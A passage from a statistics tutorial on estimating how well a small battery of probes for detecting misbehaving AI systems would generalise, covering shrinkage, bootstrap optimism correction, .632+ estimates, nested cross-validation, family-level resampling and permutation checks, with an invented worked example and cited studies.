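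Defenders of shrinkage reply that the fault lies with particular methods. Van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025), in *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, argue that much of the criticism concerns ridge and lasso with one cross-validated penalty for all predictors. An evaluator could instead penalise probes with a strong rationale less than speculative ones. *Penalized Regression Methods With Modified Cross‐Validation and Bootstrap Tuning* (2024) keeps ridge and lasso but changes how the analyst sets the penalty. Ordinary cross-validation finds the best penalty for a sample smaller than the real one, which may be why ridge tends to shrink too much. But the paper's tests use sample sizes close to those that need little shrinkage. Riley and colleagues themselves agree that penalties help on average, and they found bootstrap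 estimates steadier in small samples.

The bootstrap also did better in the newest comparison. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, simulated about 14,000 usable settings with 250 datasets each. On average, the formula missed the ideal factor by 0.077 and the bootstrap missed it by 0.024. The formula shrank too little when the model's true AUC was high and too much when it was low. These are averages over many datasets, and in a single small one the bootstrap factor could still be far off. They also simulated no selection of predictors and removed the settings in which the average factor was negative, so their results are weak evidence about a battery of ten probes chosen from 500. For such a battery, the bootstrap would have to repeat the whole selection in every resample.

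None of these replies makes 60 systems enough for fitted weights. Pate and colleagues give a formula, proposed earlier by Riley and others, for the sample size at which the expected factor is $S$:

$$N = \frac{p}{(S-1)\,\ln(1-R^2/S)}$$

Here $p$ is the number of candidate predictors before any selection and $R^2$ is the share of variation the model will explain. A battery with a true AUC of 0.75 has an $R^2$ of about 0.19. A shrinkage factor of 0.9 would then require about 420 AI systems for ten probes fixed in advance, and about 21,000 for ten probes chosen from 500. In the simulations, the formula gave slightly too few cases at this AUC. With 60 systems, the evaluator should use equal weights and report how the battery ranks systems, without turning the scores into probabilities of misbehaviour.

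## Correcting the validation score by bootstrap

To measure optimism directly, the evaluator would have to draw another 60 AI systems from the same population, use them to choose ten probes in the same way, and test the resulting battery on many more systems. The *bootstrap* uses her existing sample in place of the population. She draws new samples from her 60 systems, builds a battery on each, and checks how much better each battery does on the sample she built it on than on the original 60. The statistician Bradley Efron developed this way of correcting a prediction rule in the 1980s, and Frank Harrell and colleagues set it out for medical prediction models in 1996.

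### The procedure

1. Build the battery on all 60 systems and record its apparent AUC.
2. Draw 60 systems at random from the 60, putting each one back before the next draw. Some systems will appear more than once and others not at all.
3. On this resample, repeat every step that used the data: dropping dull probes, choosing the ten, setting any penalty and fitting any weights. The new battery will usually contain different probes.
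4. Compute the new battery's AUC on the resample.
5. Compute the same battery's AUC on the original 60 systems, without changing it.
6. Subtract the second AUC from the first.
7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 several hundred times, average the differences, and subtract that average from the apparent AUC in step 1.

If $m_0$ is the battery built on the original data $s_0$, and $m_b$ is the battery built on resample $s_b$, then with $B$ resamples

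$$\text{AUC}_{\text{corrected}} = \text{AUC}(m_0,s_0) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big[\text{AUC}(m_b,s_b)-\text{AUC}(m_b,s_0)\big]$$

Suppose the battery in the invented example has an apparent AUC of 0.90. Over 500 resamples, the new batteries average 0.95 on the resamples that produced them and 0.84 on the original systems. The estimated optimism is the difference, 0.11, so the corrected AUC is 0.90 − 0.11 = 0.79.

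The resamples give a higher score than the original data, 0.95 instead of 0.90, because each contains only about 38 different systems, with copies making up the rest of the 60. A search through 500 probes can fit 38 systems more closely than 60. The 0.84 is not the corrected score either, for reasons explained below.

The correction removes the average bias but not the chance error in a particular sample. Even if the estimate of optimism were exact and the 60 systems independent, an AUC of 0.79 would have a standard error of about 0.06, giving a 95 per cent interval from about 0.67 to 0.91. The corrected figure also describes the evaluator's whole procedure rather than one fixed set of ten probes, because each resample may lead to a different set.

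Two details of step 3 are easy to get wrong. The first is cross-validation inside a resample. If the evaluator uses it to set a penalty, she has to keep all copies of a system in the same fold. Otherwise she will test weights on copies of the systems used to fit them, and the penalty will come out too small. The second is how to handle a judgement call, such as dropping a probe because its results looked odd. A computer can't repeat that judgement 500 times, so she needs to turn it into a rule or accept that the correction leaves it out.

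### Repeating the selection in every resample

The most common error is to choose the ten probes once, on all 60 systems, and only then resample. In the battery of pure-noise probes, this leaves the inflated AUC uncorrected. The battery's score is an equally weighted sum of ten responses, so once the probes are fixed, there is nothing to refit in each resample. The AUC averages 0.93 on the resamples, the same as on the original data, so the estimated optimism is zero and the "corrected" AUC is still 0.93.

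Medical researchers often choose a few predictors from a longer list, and some have published the correction both with and without repeating that choice in every resample. In *Prediction of vancomycin-resistant phenotype in ICU-onset sterile-site Enterococcus-positive cultures*, Sun, Gu and colleagues (2026) predicted whether bacteria from intensive-care patients would resist the antibiotic vancomycin. They used 552 hospital admissions to choose 19 predictors from 141 candidates with an elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties. The bootstrap put the optimism at 0.019 when they kept the 19 predictors fixed and at 0.040 when they repeated the selection in every resample.

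Sun and colleagues could also compare these figures with the model's AUC in a later group of patients, which was 0.835. With the predictors fixed, the corrected AUCs of their five models ranged from 0.851 to 0.869, all higher than the same models' later AUCs. Repeating the selection would lower the elastic net's corrected AUC by another 0.021, to within about 0.01 of its later result. Selection may not explain the whole gap, because the patients may also have changed between the two periods. The larger figure of 0.040 still omits the effect of choosing the penalty settings, which Sun and colleagues kept fixed in both versions.

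Hao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction of pulmonary infection during chemotherapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, report that they repeated the entire selection in each resample. They had only ten candidate predictors and kept five, but their training data contained just 47 infections among 196 patients. The correction lowered the AUC from an apparent 0.786 to 0.735. The AUC was 0.765 on another 50 patients they had set aside, but only eight of those patients had an infection, and the interval of 0.562 to 0.968 is too wide to show whether the correction was right.

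*Development and internal validation of a nomogram* (Jiao, Zhou and Yin, 2026) reports a correction close to zero. The researchers built a model to identify blood clots in patients with varicose veins, using data from 423 patients, 91 of whom had clots. Three selection methods agreed on five of 24 candidate predictors. The researchers dropped one that added little, then bootstrapped the four-predictor model as if those predictors had been fixed in advance. The estimated optimism was 0.000019, so the AUC stayed at 0.837. They did repeat the selection when they bootstrapped the five-predictor model, and the optimism was still only 0.0017.

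This could mean that selection does little harm when there are few candidates and some are strong. But Jiao and colleagues' selection frequencies make the second figure hard to accept. The five predictors in the original model each reappeared in at least 94 per cent of resamples, but each of the other 19 also appeared in 52 to 75 per cent. The resampled models must therefore have had about 15 to 19 predictors on average. Models that large, fitted to 91 cases, would normally show much more optimism than 0.0017. Jiao and colleagues also say that the figure for their final model does not fully account for the step in which they dropped a predictor.

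Selection frequencies are also weak evidence that a predictor is real. Sun and colleagues required each predictor to appear in at least half of 100 resamples. In the invented noise pool, about three of the original ten probes would reappear in a typical resample's top ten, and the single best probe would reappear in slightly more than half of resamples. The resamples come from the same 60 systems, so a probe that looked predictive by chance in the original data tends to look predictive in the resamples too.

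### Why some optimism remains

The same luck inflates the AUC in step 5. The chance that a particular system is missing from a resample is $(59/60)^{60}$, or about 36 per cent, and it approaches 36.8 per cent as the sample grows. So when the evaluator scores a new battery on the original 60 systems, the evaluator has already used about 38 of them to choose its probes. The difference in step 6 is therefore too small.

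This matters little with few candidates and fixed predictors, but it matters a great deal with 500 probes. In the noise pool, a probe's correlation with the labels in a resample reflects chance in both the original sample and the resampling. A calculation like the earlier one for the apparent AUC gives batteries an average AUC of about 0.96 on their resamples and 0.80 on the original data. The evaluator would therefore estimate the optimism at 0.16 when it is really 0.43. Even after repeating the selection in every resample, she would report a corrected AUC of about 0.77 for a battery with a true AUC of 0.5.

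So the corrected AUC of 0.79 in the worked case is less reassuring than it looks. To find out what a worthless battery would score in her own pool, the evaluator can shuffle the labels among the systems and rerun the whole correction several times. If the shuffled labels also give corrected AUCs near 0.77, then 0.79 is hardly any evidence that the battery predicts the real labels.

### The .632 and .632+ estimates

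The systems missing from a resample were not used to choose its battery, so they provide a fairer test. The *out-of-bag* AUC is the battery's AUC on those systems alone, averaged over resamples. It tends to be too low, because a battery chosen on 38 distinct systems is usually worse than one chosen on 60.

Efron's *.632 estimate* combines the two:

$$\text{AUC}_{.632} = 0.368\,\text{AUC}_{\text{app}} + 0.632\,\text{AUC}_{\text{oob}}$$

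where $\text{AUC}_{\text{app}}$ is the apparent AUC and $\text{AUC}_{\text{oob}}$ the out-of-bag one. The weight of 0.632 is the share of systems that a resample of a large sample contains. For the noise battery, with an apparent AUC of 0.93 and an out-of-bag AUC of 0.50, the estimate is

$$0.368\times0.93+0.632\times0.50=0.66$$

which is still too high. The formula always gives the apparent AUC more than a third of the weight, even when that AUC is entirely luck.

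Efron and Robert Tibshirani corrected this in 1997 with the *.632+ estimate*, which relies less on the apparent performance when there is more sign of overfitting. They wrote it for error rates. For the AUC, where 0.5 is chance, the *relative overfitting rate* is

$$R=\frac{\text{AUC}_{\text{app}}-\text{AUC}_{\text{oob}}}{\text{AUC}_{\text{app}}-0.5}$$

This is the fraction of the battery's apparent advantage over chance that disappears on the left-out systems. The out-of-bag AUC then gets the weight $w$:

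$$w=\frac{0.632}{1-0.368R},\qquad \text{AUC}_{.632+}=(1-w)\,\text{AUC}_{\text{app}}+w\,\text{AUC}_{\text{oob}}$$

If the out-of-bag AUC is below 0.5, the evaluator replaces it with 0.5, and if it is above the apparent AUC, she sets $R$ to zero. The weight $w$ ranges from 0.632 with no overfitting, where the two estimates agree, to 1 with complete overfitting, where the apparent AUC has no weight.

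For the noise battery, $R$ = 0.43/0.43 = 1, so $w$ = 1 and the estimate is 0.50, which is correct.

Suppose the battery in the worked case, with its apparent AUC of 0.90, has an out-of-bag AUC of 0.74. Then $R$ = 0.16/0.40 = 0.40 and $w$ = 0.632/(1 − 0.147) = 0.74. The .632+ estimate is 0.26 × 0.90 + 0.74 × 0.74 = 0.78. The .632 estimate would be 0.80, and the optimism bootstrap gave 0.79, so the choice of method makes almost no difference for this battery.

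The methods disagree when more of the validation score comes from selection. The following figures are for the pure-noise pool and the partly real pool described earlier, with 60 independent systems.

| Pool | Apparent | Optimism bootstrap | Out-of-bag | .632 | .632+ | True AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure noise | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Partly real | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

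These are approximate averages, and a single sample could give a value well above or below them. The exact agreement between .632+ and the true AUC in the second row is partly luck. The optimism bootstrap overestimates the AUC by 0.13 even in the pool with real signal. An evaluator with this many candidates should therefore prefer .632+ and report the out-of-bag AUC beside it.

### Resampling whole families

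The out-of-bag AUC is a fair test only if the left-out systems are independent of those in the resample. In the invented example, each system has four relatives in its family. If the evaluator draws systems one at a time, about 98.5 per cent of the left-out systems will have at least one relative in the resample. If relatives respond alike and share a label, the battery is in effect tested on the same systems used to build it. In the extreme case where relatives answer identically, .632+ would show hardly any overfitting even for a battery of noise probes.

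She should therefore draw families instead of systems. In step 2 she draws 12 families with replacement from the 12, and includes all five members of a family each time she draws it. A typical resample then contains about eight different families and leaves out about four. None of the roughly 20 systems left out has a relative in the resample. The other steps stay the same.

If every family has only one kind of label, with six misbehaving families and six well-behaved ones, she should draw six from each group so that no resample is badly unbalanced. About 3 per cent of resamples will include all six families of one kind. Those resamples have no out-of-bag families of that kind, so she can't compute an out-of-bag AUC for them and can leave them out of the average.

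The family bootstrap usually gives a lower and less stable estimate, because there are only 12 independent units to draw from. More resamples reduce the random error from resampling but don't add families. The estimate still assumes that future families resemble these 12.

### A comparison with later performance

Coley, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical evaluation of internal validation methods for prediction in large-scale clinical data*, compared three internal estimates of model performance with performance on later data. They predicted suicide in the 90 days after a mental health visit from more than a hundred predictors. The development data covered 9.6 million visits between 2009 and 2014, of which 2,318 were followed by a suicide. The later data covered 3.8 million visits between 2015 and 2017. One patient could have many visits, so in the bootstrap they resampled patients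 and kept each patient's visits together, as an evaluator should keep families together.

The model was a *random forest*, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Coley and colleagues built one forest on a random half of the patients and tested it on the other half. They built another on all the patients and estimated its AUC by five-fold cross-validation and, separately, by the optimism bootstrap.

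| Model and method | Internal AUC | Later AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Half the patients, tested on the other half | 0.846 | 0.814 |
| All patients, cross-validation | 0.832 | 0.811 |
| All patients, optimism bootstrap | 0.878 | 0.811 |

The bootstrap overestimated the AUC by 0.067, compared with 0.021 for cross-validation and 0.032 for the split sample. Its 95 per cent interval, 0.861 to 0.890, lay entirely above the interval for the later AUC, 0.768 to 0.849. The error would also have affected decisions, because the bootstrap estimate was that flagging the tenth of visits with the highest risk scores would catch 63 per cent of those followed by a suicide. In the later data it caught 53 per cent, close to the cross-validation estimate of 50.5 per cent.

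Patients and record-keeping changed between the two periods, which probably explains part of the drop for all three methods, but this can't explain why the bootstrap did so much worse than cross-validation on the same model. Coley and colleagues attribute that difference to the overlap between each resample and the original data. They expect the .632 and .632+ estimates to have a similar problem, because both also include performance on data used to build the model, but they did not test them.

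Earlier studies had found the optimism bootstrap accurate, mostly for logistic regression with a few predictors in small samples. The suicide study differs in its model, its sample size, its number of predictors and the rarity of its outcome, and Coley and colleagues say they can't tell which difference caused the failure. They suspect the random forest's ability to fit more complex patterns as it gets more data. Searching 500 candidates for ten probes also gives an evaluator a great deal of freedom to fit chance patterns. Her case is therefore probably closer to the forest than to a regression with fixed predictors, even though her equally weighted battery looks much simpler than a forest.

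### Choosing a maximum and the m-out-of-N bootstrap

In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness when correcting the inflated top scores on public leaderboards. They select AI models instead of probes, and their sampling noise comes from the limited number of tasks.

The usual way to estimate how much the winner's score is inflated is to resample the $N$ tasks, rank the models again, and compare the new winner's score in the resample with its score on all the tasks. This works poorly when several models are equally good. Their observed scores differ only by chance, but those differences carry over into the resamples, so a model that scored high by chance in the original data is more likely to win each resample. The comparison measures only the inflation that resampling adds and misses the part of the new winner's lead that came from chance in the original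 data.

The *m-out-of-N bootstrap* draws fewer tasks, $m$ instead of $N$. Scores on fewer tasks are noisier, so the old chance differences matter less and the tied models compete on nearly equal terms. The inflation in these small resamples is larger than in the full data, so Xu and colleagues scale it back down:

$$\hat b = \sqrt{\frac{m}{N}}\times\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\text{winner's score in resample }b-\text{its score on all }N\text{ tasks}\big)$$

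They set $m$ to $N^{0.9}$, which is 268 for 500 tasks.

In the simple case where all the candidates are truly equal and their chance errors are independent and roughly normal, the method recovers a fraction $1/\sqrt{1+m/N}$ of the inflation. This is 71 per cent for the ordinary bootstrap, where $m=N$, and 81 per cent for $m=268$ tasks out of $N=500$. It approaches 100 per cent as $m$ becomes a very small part of $N$.

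Xu and colleagues found similar fractions when they simulated 100 leaderboards modelled on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which coding agents fix real software issues. Because they knew each simulated model's true score, they could measure how much error remained in the winner's score after each correction.

| Correction | Average overstatement (points) | Typical error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.41 | 1.97 |
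| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| m-out-of-N bootstrap | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Empirical Bayes | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

The m-out-of-N version removed 85 per cent of the average bias, compared with 68 per cent for the ordinary bootstrap. The typical error of a single estimate fell only from 1.62 to 1.55 points, because most of that error is chance variation that no correction can remove. Sample splitting had the least bias, but its estimates varied more from one leaderboard to the next.

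Xu and colleagues also tested the method on real data from 14 benchmarks. They repeatedly split each benchmark's tasks into halves, chose a winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. On the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, the two leaders were tied at 79.2 per cent, with an estimated inflation of 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Tasks from the same code repository might resemble each other, as models from one family do, but resampling whole repositories instead of single tasks hardly changed the correction on this benchmark.

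The method can overcorrect when one candidate is clearly best. In a simulation with two models 10 points apart on 500 tasks, the winner's score was inflated by less than 0.01 points on average, but the method subtracted 0.18. No single $m$ is best for every case, because small resamples work well when many candidates are tied and larger ones when candidates really differ. Xu and colleagues know of no general way to choose $m$ that comes with a guarantee.

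The method is less promising for an evaluator with 60 systems, whose $m$ would be 39. In the invented noise pool, the ten chosen probes have an average correlation of 0.31 with the labels, all of it due to chance. The ordinary bootstrap would estimate that inflation at about 0.22, and drawing 39 systems would raise the estimate only to about 0.24. Drawing 15 would raise it to about 0.28, but 15 systems are very few for choosing ten probes. The mathematical guarantee also assumes a fixed number of candidates and a growing number of tasks, while she has far more candidates than systems.

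The scaling factor also doesn't suit a battery. It is right for the average score of one winning model, but a battery combines ten winners, and its AUC can't exceed 1 however small the resample. An evaluator could still use the m-out-of-N bootstrap to check how inflated her individual probe correlations are. For the battery's AUC, she could use the out-of-bag systems, which need no such scaling. Nested cross-validation applies the same principle but leaves out planned groups of systems instead of random ones.

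## Testing on systems kept out of the selection

The simplest held-out test is a single split. In the invented example, the evaluator sets aside four of her 12 families. These contain 20 systems, ten of which misbehave. She chooses a battery of ten probes using the other 40 systems, then uses it to score the 20 held-out systems once. Those 20 had no part in the choice, so the AUC on them is an unbiased estimate for that particular battery.

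Holding 20 of the 60 systems out of the selection produces a weaker battery and gives only a rough test of it. In the partly real pool described earlier, a battery chosen on 60 systems has a true AUC of about 0.75, while one chosen on 40 has about 0.72. On the 20 held-out systems, an AUC of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.12 and a 95 per cent interval from 0.49 to 0.95, and a worthless battery would score that high about one time in 20. These figures treat the 20 systems as independent. If the members of each family answer alike and share a label, the test has only four cases, and a worthless battery would rank the two misbehaving families above the two well-behaved ones one time in six.

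### Held-out probes and held-out systems

An evaluator can also hold out probes, but this doesn't show whether the score will hold on new systems. Suppose each noise probe in the invented pool measures a stable quirk unrelated to misbehaviour, such as a habit of answering in long lists. The evaluator chooses ten probes, writes a new version of each, and runs the new versions on the same 60 systems. The AUC is about 0.93 again, because the systems still have the same quirks and the same labels. On 60 new systems it would be about 0.5. The quirks matched the labels of the original systems by chance, and only testing on new systems can reveal this.

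Holding out items is the right test when someone selects a system, a judge or a prompt and wants to know how it will do on new items. Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer (2026), in *Model validation in machine learning*, give the general rule of holding out whatever will be new when the result is used. If a model that reads brain recordings is meant for new people, repeatedly splitting the recordings at random would give a very steady score, but that score would measure performance on people the model had already seen. An evaluator who wants to claim that new probes will work on new systems has to hold out both probes and systems.

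### Cross-validation

Cross-validation uses every system for testing once. With 12 families, the evaluator could proceed as follows:

1. Divide the families into six folds of two, each with five misbehaving and five well-behaved systems if possible.
2. Leave out one fold and choose ten probes from scratch on the other 50 systems.
3. Score the ten left-out systems with that battery and compute the AUC over their 25 pairs.
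4. Do the same for the other five folds and average the six AUCs.

The average, like the bootstrap figure, describes the evaluator's procedure, here applied to 50 systems, rather than any of the six batteries or the final one she builds on all 60. In the partly real pool, the average would be about 0.73, slightly below the final battery's 0.75. In the noise pool, it would be 0.50 if she chose the probes again in every fold. If she instead chose them on all 60 systems before making the folds, the average would be 0.93, as with the bootstrap. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this mistake with very similar invented data: 60 cases, random labels and 10,000 noise features.

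Step 3 compares systems only within a fold because different batteries give scores on different scales. Pooling the scores can also introduce a bias, which is easiest to see when the evaluator leaves out one system at a time. Suppose 30 of 60 systems misbehave, and a model has learned only how common misbehaviour is. When a misbehaving system is left out, 29 of the other 59 misbehave, so the model gives it a 49 per cent chance of misbehaving. It gives every well-behaved system a 51 per cent chance. The pooled AUC is therefore 0, although an uninformative model should score 0.5. The evaluator can remove this bias by using folds with the same share of misbehaving systems. Nesting does not remove it, according to *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024).

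### Nested cross-validation

The procedure so far has no settings to tune. Suppose the evaluator wants the data to decide whether the battery should have 5, 10 or 20 probes. She could cross-validate all three lengths and keep the best, but its AUC would be too high because it is the highest of three noisy figures. *Test Error Estimation after Model Selection Using Validation Error* (2018) makes this point about tuning in general. Nested cross-validation avoids the problem with a second loop inside the first:

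1. Leave out an outer fold of two families.
2. Divide the other ten families into five inner folds. For each length, choose probes on eight families, test them on two, and average over the five folds. Keep the length with the best average.
3. Choose that number of probes using all ten families.
4. Score the two families in the outer fold.
5. Repeat for the other outer folds and average their AUCs.

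The inner loop selects the length, step 3 selects the probes, and the outer loop selects nothing. *Bootstrapping the Out-of-sample Predictions for Efficient and Accurate Cross-Validation* (2017) explains that this is ordinary cross-validation of a procedure that includes its own tuning. The selected length may differ between outer folds, which is fine because the average describes the whole procedure. The evaluator then runs steps 2 and 3 once more on all 60 systems to get the battery she will use. Baygin and colleagues point out that this final run gives no new estimate of performance, so she reports the outer average for it.

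Nested cross-validation needs little computing here. Six outer folds, five inner folds and three lengths mean 6 × (5 × 3 + 1) = 96 rounds of choosing probes, all from responses the evaluator already has. The statistical drawback is more serious. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) quotes a 2006 finding by Varma and Simon that the nested estimate is "almost unbiased", but *RobustModelMaker* (2026) cites evidence that it also varies more in small samples. With 60 systems, the evaluator is usually better off committing in her written plan to ten probes with equal weights. She then has nothing to tune, so she can use plain cross-validation.

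She should not calculate a confidence interval from the spread of the six fold AUCs, because the folds share most of their training systems. *Cross-validation* (2021) describes another algorithm, also called nested cross-validation, which estimates the error of the cross-validated figure. *Is K-fold cross validation the best model selection method for Machine Learning?* (2024) found that nested intervals contained the true value more often than ordinary ones, but were unstable and too wide in small samples.

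### Selection stability across folds

A probe selected in several folds is no more trustworthy than one that reappears in many bootstrap resamples. Any two of the six folds share 40 of their 50 training systems, so even in the noise pool, their selections would share about four of ten probes.

A stricter check is to choose ten probes using six families and another ten using the other six. With pure noise, the two batteries would share 0.2 probes on average. With the partly real pool, they would share only about 0.6, because 30 systems are too few to rank 500 probes reliably. If the batteries share several probes, those probes are probably strong, but if they share none, the evaluator has learned very little.

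### The permutation check

The evaluator can also test her cross-validated AUC by shuffling the labels, as she did for the bootstrap. She shuffles them perhaps 1,000 times, each time rerunning every step from the first filter to the cross-validated AUC. The p-value is the share of all runs, including the one with the real labels, whose AUC is at least as high as the AUC from the real labels.

The shuffle has to account for families. If all five members of a family have the same label, she moves the five labels as a block. Shuffling them one by one would remove the similarity within families that makes large chance correlations more likely, so a lucky result would look like stronger evidence than it is. With six misbehaving and six well-behaved families, there are 924 ways to assign the labels, so the p-value can't fall below about 0.001. If each family contains both kinds of system, she can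 shuffle labels within families, which tests whether the battery can distinguish misbehaving from well-behaved systems in the same family.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, applied this check to a search through 1,024 attention heads, which are small components of a language model. Robbani wanted to find a head whose internal representation of demographic groups matched how differently those groups answer opinion surveys. For each of six pairs of attributes, such as age and political party, Robbani repeatedly shuffled the group labels and recorded the highest correlation among the 1,024 heads each time. The cutoff for the top 5 per cent of these correlations ranged from 0.34 to 0.46, depending on the attributes. With the correct labels, the best heads reached 0.45 to 0.74 and exceeded the cutoff for all six pairs.

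A permutation test can show that a selected score is better than chance, but the score can still be inflated. For age and party, the best head's correlation fell from 0.74 to about 0.6 when Robbani chose the head on some of the data and scored it on the rest. For race and religion, it fell from 0.45 to between 0.21 and 0.32, even though the permutation p-value was 0.016. The evaluator needs held-out data to estimate how strong the correlation is.

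In a separate experiment, Robbani used 20 questions for each of 12 pairs of demographic groups, which gave 240 results, and permuted the 12 pairs instead of the 240 results. An evaluator with 60 systems in 12 families should likewise permute the families rather than the individual systems.

### Three recent measurements

*Choosing a panel of judges.* *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tests how AI models respond to users in a suicidal crisis. Three language models judge each reply by majority vote. Rein and colleagues tried all 455 possible three-model panels from 15 candidates and kept the one that agreed best with three clinicians on replies to 75 conversations. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

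The winning panel had a kappa of 0.732 on the conversations used to choose it. Leaving out one conversation at a time and choosing the panel again gave a kappa of 0.726 on the left-out conversations. Five-fold cross-validation, repeated 20 times, gave 0.721, so the original score was about 0.01 too high. Leaving out one conversation changed the winner in only two of 75 cases, so the whole drop of 0.006 comes from those two conversations. With five folds, the original panel won only about half the time, but its replacements were nearly as good. These figures apply to new conversations, but only four AI models wrote the replies, so the figures don't show how well the panel would judge a fifth model.

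A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved partway through training. In *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026) used 75 training runs with 10 to 31 checkpoints each. They split the test questions in half, chose the most accurate checkpoint on one half, and compared it with the final checkpoint on both halves. The chosen checkpoint beat the final one by 1.33 percentage points on the half used to choose it, but by only 0.05 points on the other half. The difference between these two gains was 1.29 points (95 per cent interval 1.01 to 1.59), so almost all of the apparent gain was luck.

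Chang and colleagues also tried a rule that never used the correct answers and instead kept the checkpoint whose answers most often agreed with the majority of checkpoints. This rule still had an optimism of 0.31 points, because they scored the checkpoint on the same questions the rule had used to choose it. Here too the study held out questions rather than models, so it measures only the luck in the choice of questions.

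Yamamoto and Kuroki (2026), in *PRISM*, tried to bring a language-model judge's scores closer to reference judgments, most of them made by people. They had the judge score each text again under instructions such as giving length more or less weight, and used the changes in score to fit a correction. One version used forward selection to choose, from 89 candidate instructions, the one to three that most improved cross-validated accuracy on development data. The other kept all 74 to 85 instructions that reliably moved the judge's score and shrank their weights with a ridge penalty. The following figures are the share of held-out pairs of texts that each version ordered correctly.

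| Benchmark | Uncorrected judge | Forward selection | Large pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANNA (stories) | 0.659 | 0.726 | 0.723 |
| Topical-Chat (dialogue) | 0.835 | 0.812 | 0.837 |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 0.739 | 0.729 | 0.755 |
| MT-Bench (conversation) | 0.818 | 0.831 | 0.828 |
| JudgeBench (correctness) | 0.789 | 0.780 | 0.791 |

On three of the five benchmarks, forward selection made the judge worse than it was with no correction. Every instruction it added had raised the cross-validated accuracy on the development data, but using that accuracy to choose instructions makes it optimistic too. The differences are small, and Topical-Chat had only 26 contexts for development and 34 for testing. The benchmarks had also influenced the design of the method, and 43 MT-Bench questions had one turn in the development data and the other in the test data. The results still give reason to doubt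 that a few selected items will beat a large pool with shrunken weights.

The optimism was much smaller in DistressBench than in the noise example because chance produced smaller differences between the candidates. All 455 panels judged the same replies, many shared a judge, and each kappa rested on 2,908 judgements. The paired comparison between the winner and its nearest rival had a standard error of about 0.005, which suggests that the chance error specific to each panel had a standard deviation of about 0.003. The best of 455 equally good and independent panels would score about three times that above the average, or 0.01, which is close to the optimism Rein and colleagues measured. Even the panel ranked 308th had a kappa of 0.718.

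In the noise example, the chance variation in each probe's correlation is 0.13 because each correlation is based on only 60 labels. The evaluator also adds up ten lucky probes, whereas Rein and colleagues kept one panel. The amount of independent data behind each comparison and the number of lucky winners in the final score can together explain the difference between the two cases. The number of candidates can't, since it is about the same in both (455 and 500).

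### The cost of a small test set

A held-out score can be free of optimism and still be far off. If a short test ranks ten independent systems with a correlation of 0.90 to their full scores, the 95 per cent interval is roughly 0.62 to 0.98. The usual calculation converts the correlation to a scale on which its error is nearly normal:

$$\tfrac12\ln\frac{1+0.90}{1-0.90} \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{10-3}} = 1.47 \pm 0.74$$

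Converting the ends back gives 0.62 and 0.98. The evaluator would need about 31 independent systems to raise the lower end to 0.80. Spagliardi and colleagues averaged over many random splits, holding out ten models at a time. This makes the figure depend less on any one split but adds no new models.

With 60 systems, a single split usually makes poor use of the data. The rough figures below are for the partly real pool with independent systems, where the final battery's true AUC is 0.75.

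| Method | Average estimate | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Split into 40 and 20 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| Six-fold cross-validation | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| Optimism bootstrap | 0.88 | at least 0.13 |

The held-out split has about as much error as the optimism bootstrap, but its estimate can be too high or too low, while the bootstrap's is nearly always too high. Cross-validation is more accurate than both, as it was in the suicide study by Coley and colleagues, and the .632+ estimate is a reasonable alternative. All the errors grow if families resemble each other.

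An advantage of a single split is that someone else can withhold the labels of 20 systems until the battery is final, so the evaluator can't use them to choose tests. Cross-validation avoids inflated scores only if her code repeats every step of the selection in each fold. This is a good reason to use a split when new systems arrive after she has built the battery, since she gives up no development data for it.

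### Looking at the same held-out systems again

Suppose the evaluator tests her battery on the 20 held-out systems, then changes the filter, builds another battery and tests again. If she keeps the battery with the best score, she has used the held-out systems for selection, even though she never used them to choose individual probes. If all her batteries are worthless, each AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.13. The best of five unrelated attempts would then average 0.65, and the best of 20 would average 0.75, as high as the true AUC of the useful battery.

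In 2015, Cynthia Dwork and colleagues published a partial remedy in *Science* called the reusable holdout. The analyst never sees the held-out data directly. For each question, a program compares the results on the development and held-out data. If they agree closely, it returns the development result, which tells the analyst almost nothing new about the held-out cases. Otherwise, it returns the held-out result with random noise added.

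Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, designed a similar safeguard for machine learning competitions, where entrants submit repeatedly to a public leaderboard. The leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that a competitor only cares whether she has improved on her best result, so the leaderboard doesn't need to report her other scores accurately.

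Both methods need far more held-out cases than an evaluator of AI systems has. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of cases the Ladder needs is proportional to the number of accounts that submit and to the inverse cube of the error the organiser will tolerate. Leaving out constants, an error of 0.1 requires about 1,000 cases per account. With only 20 held-out systems, the margin would have to be so wide that the leaderboard would hardly ever change.

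The evaluator is better off looking at the results on the held-out systems only once. She first fixes the battery by recording the exact wording of the ten probes, the scoring rule, the judge's exact version and any cutoff in a dated file. A colleague who holds the labels then runs the test and logs the result, whatever it is. Baygin and colleagues count the test systems as development data once the result leads her to change anything, so she then needs new systems for the next test.

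The log should also record abandoned versions and any times colleagues looked at the held-out results. If it shows that an AUC of 0.65 was the best of five attempts, readers will know that the best of five worthless batteries would have scored as high.

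## Testing on new model families and stronger models

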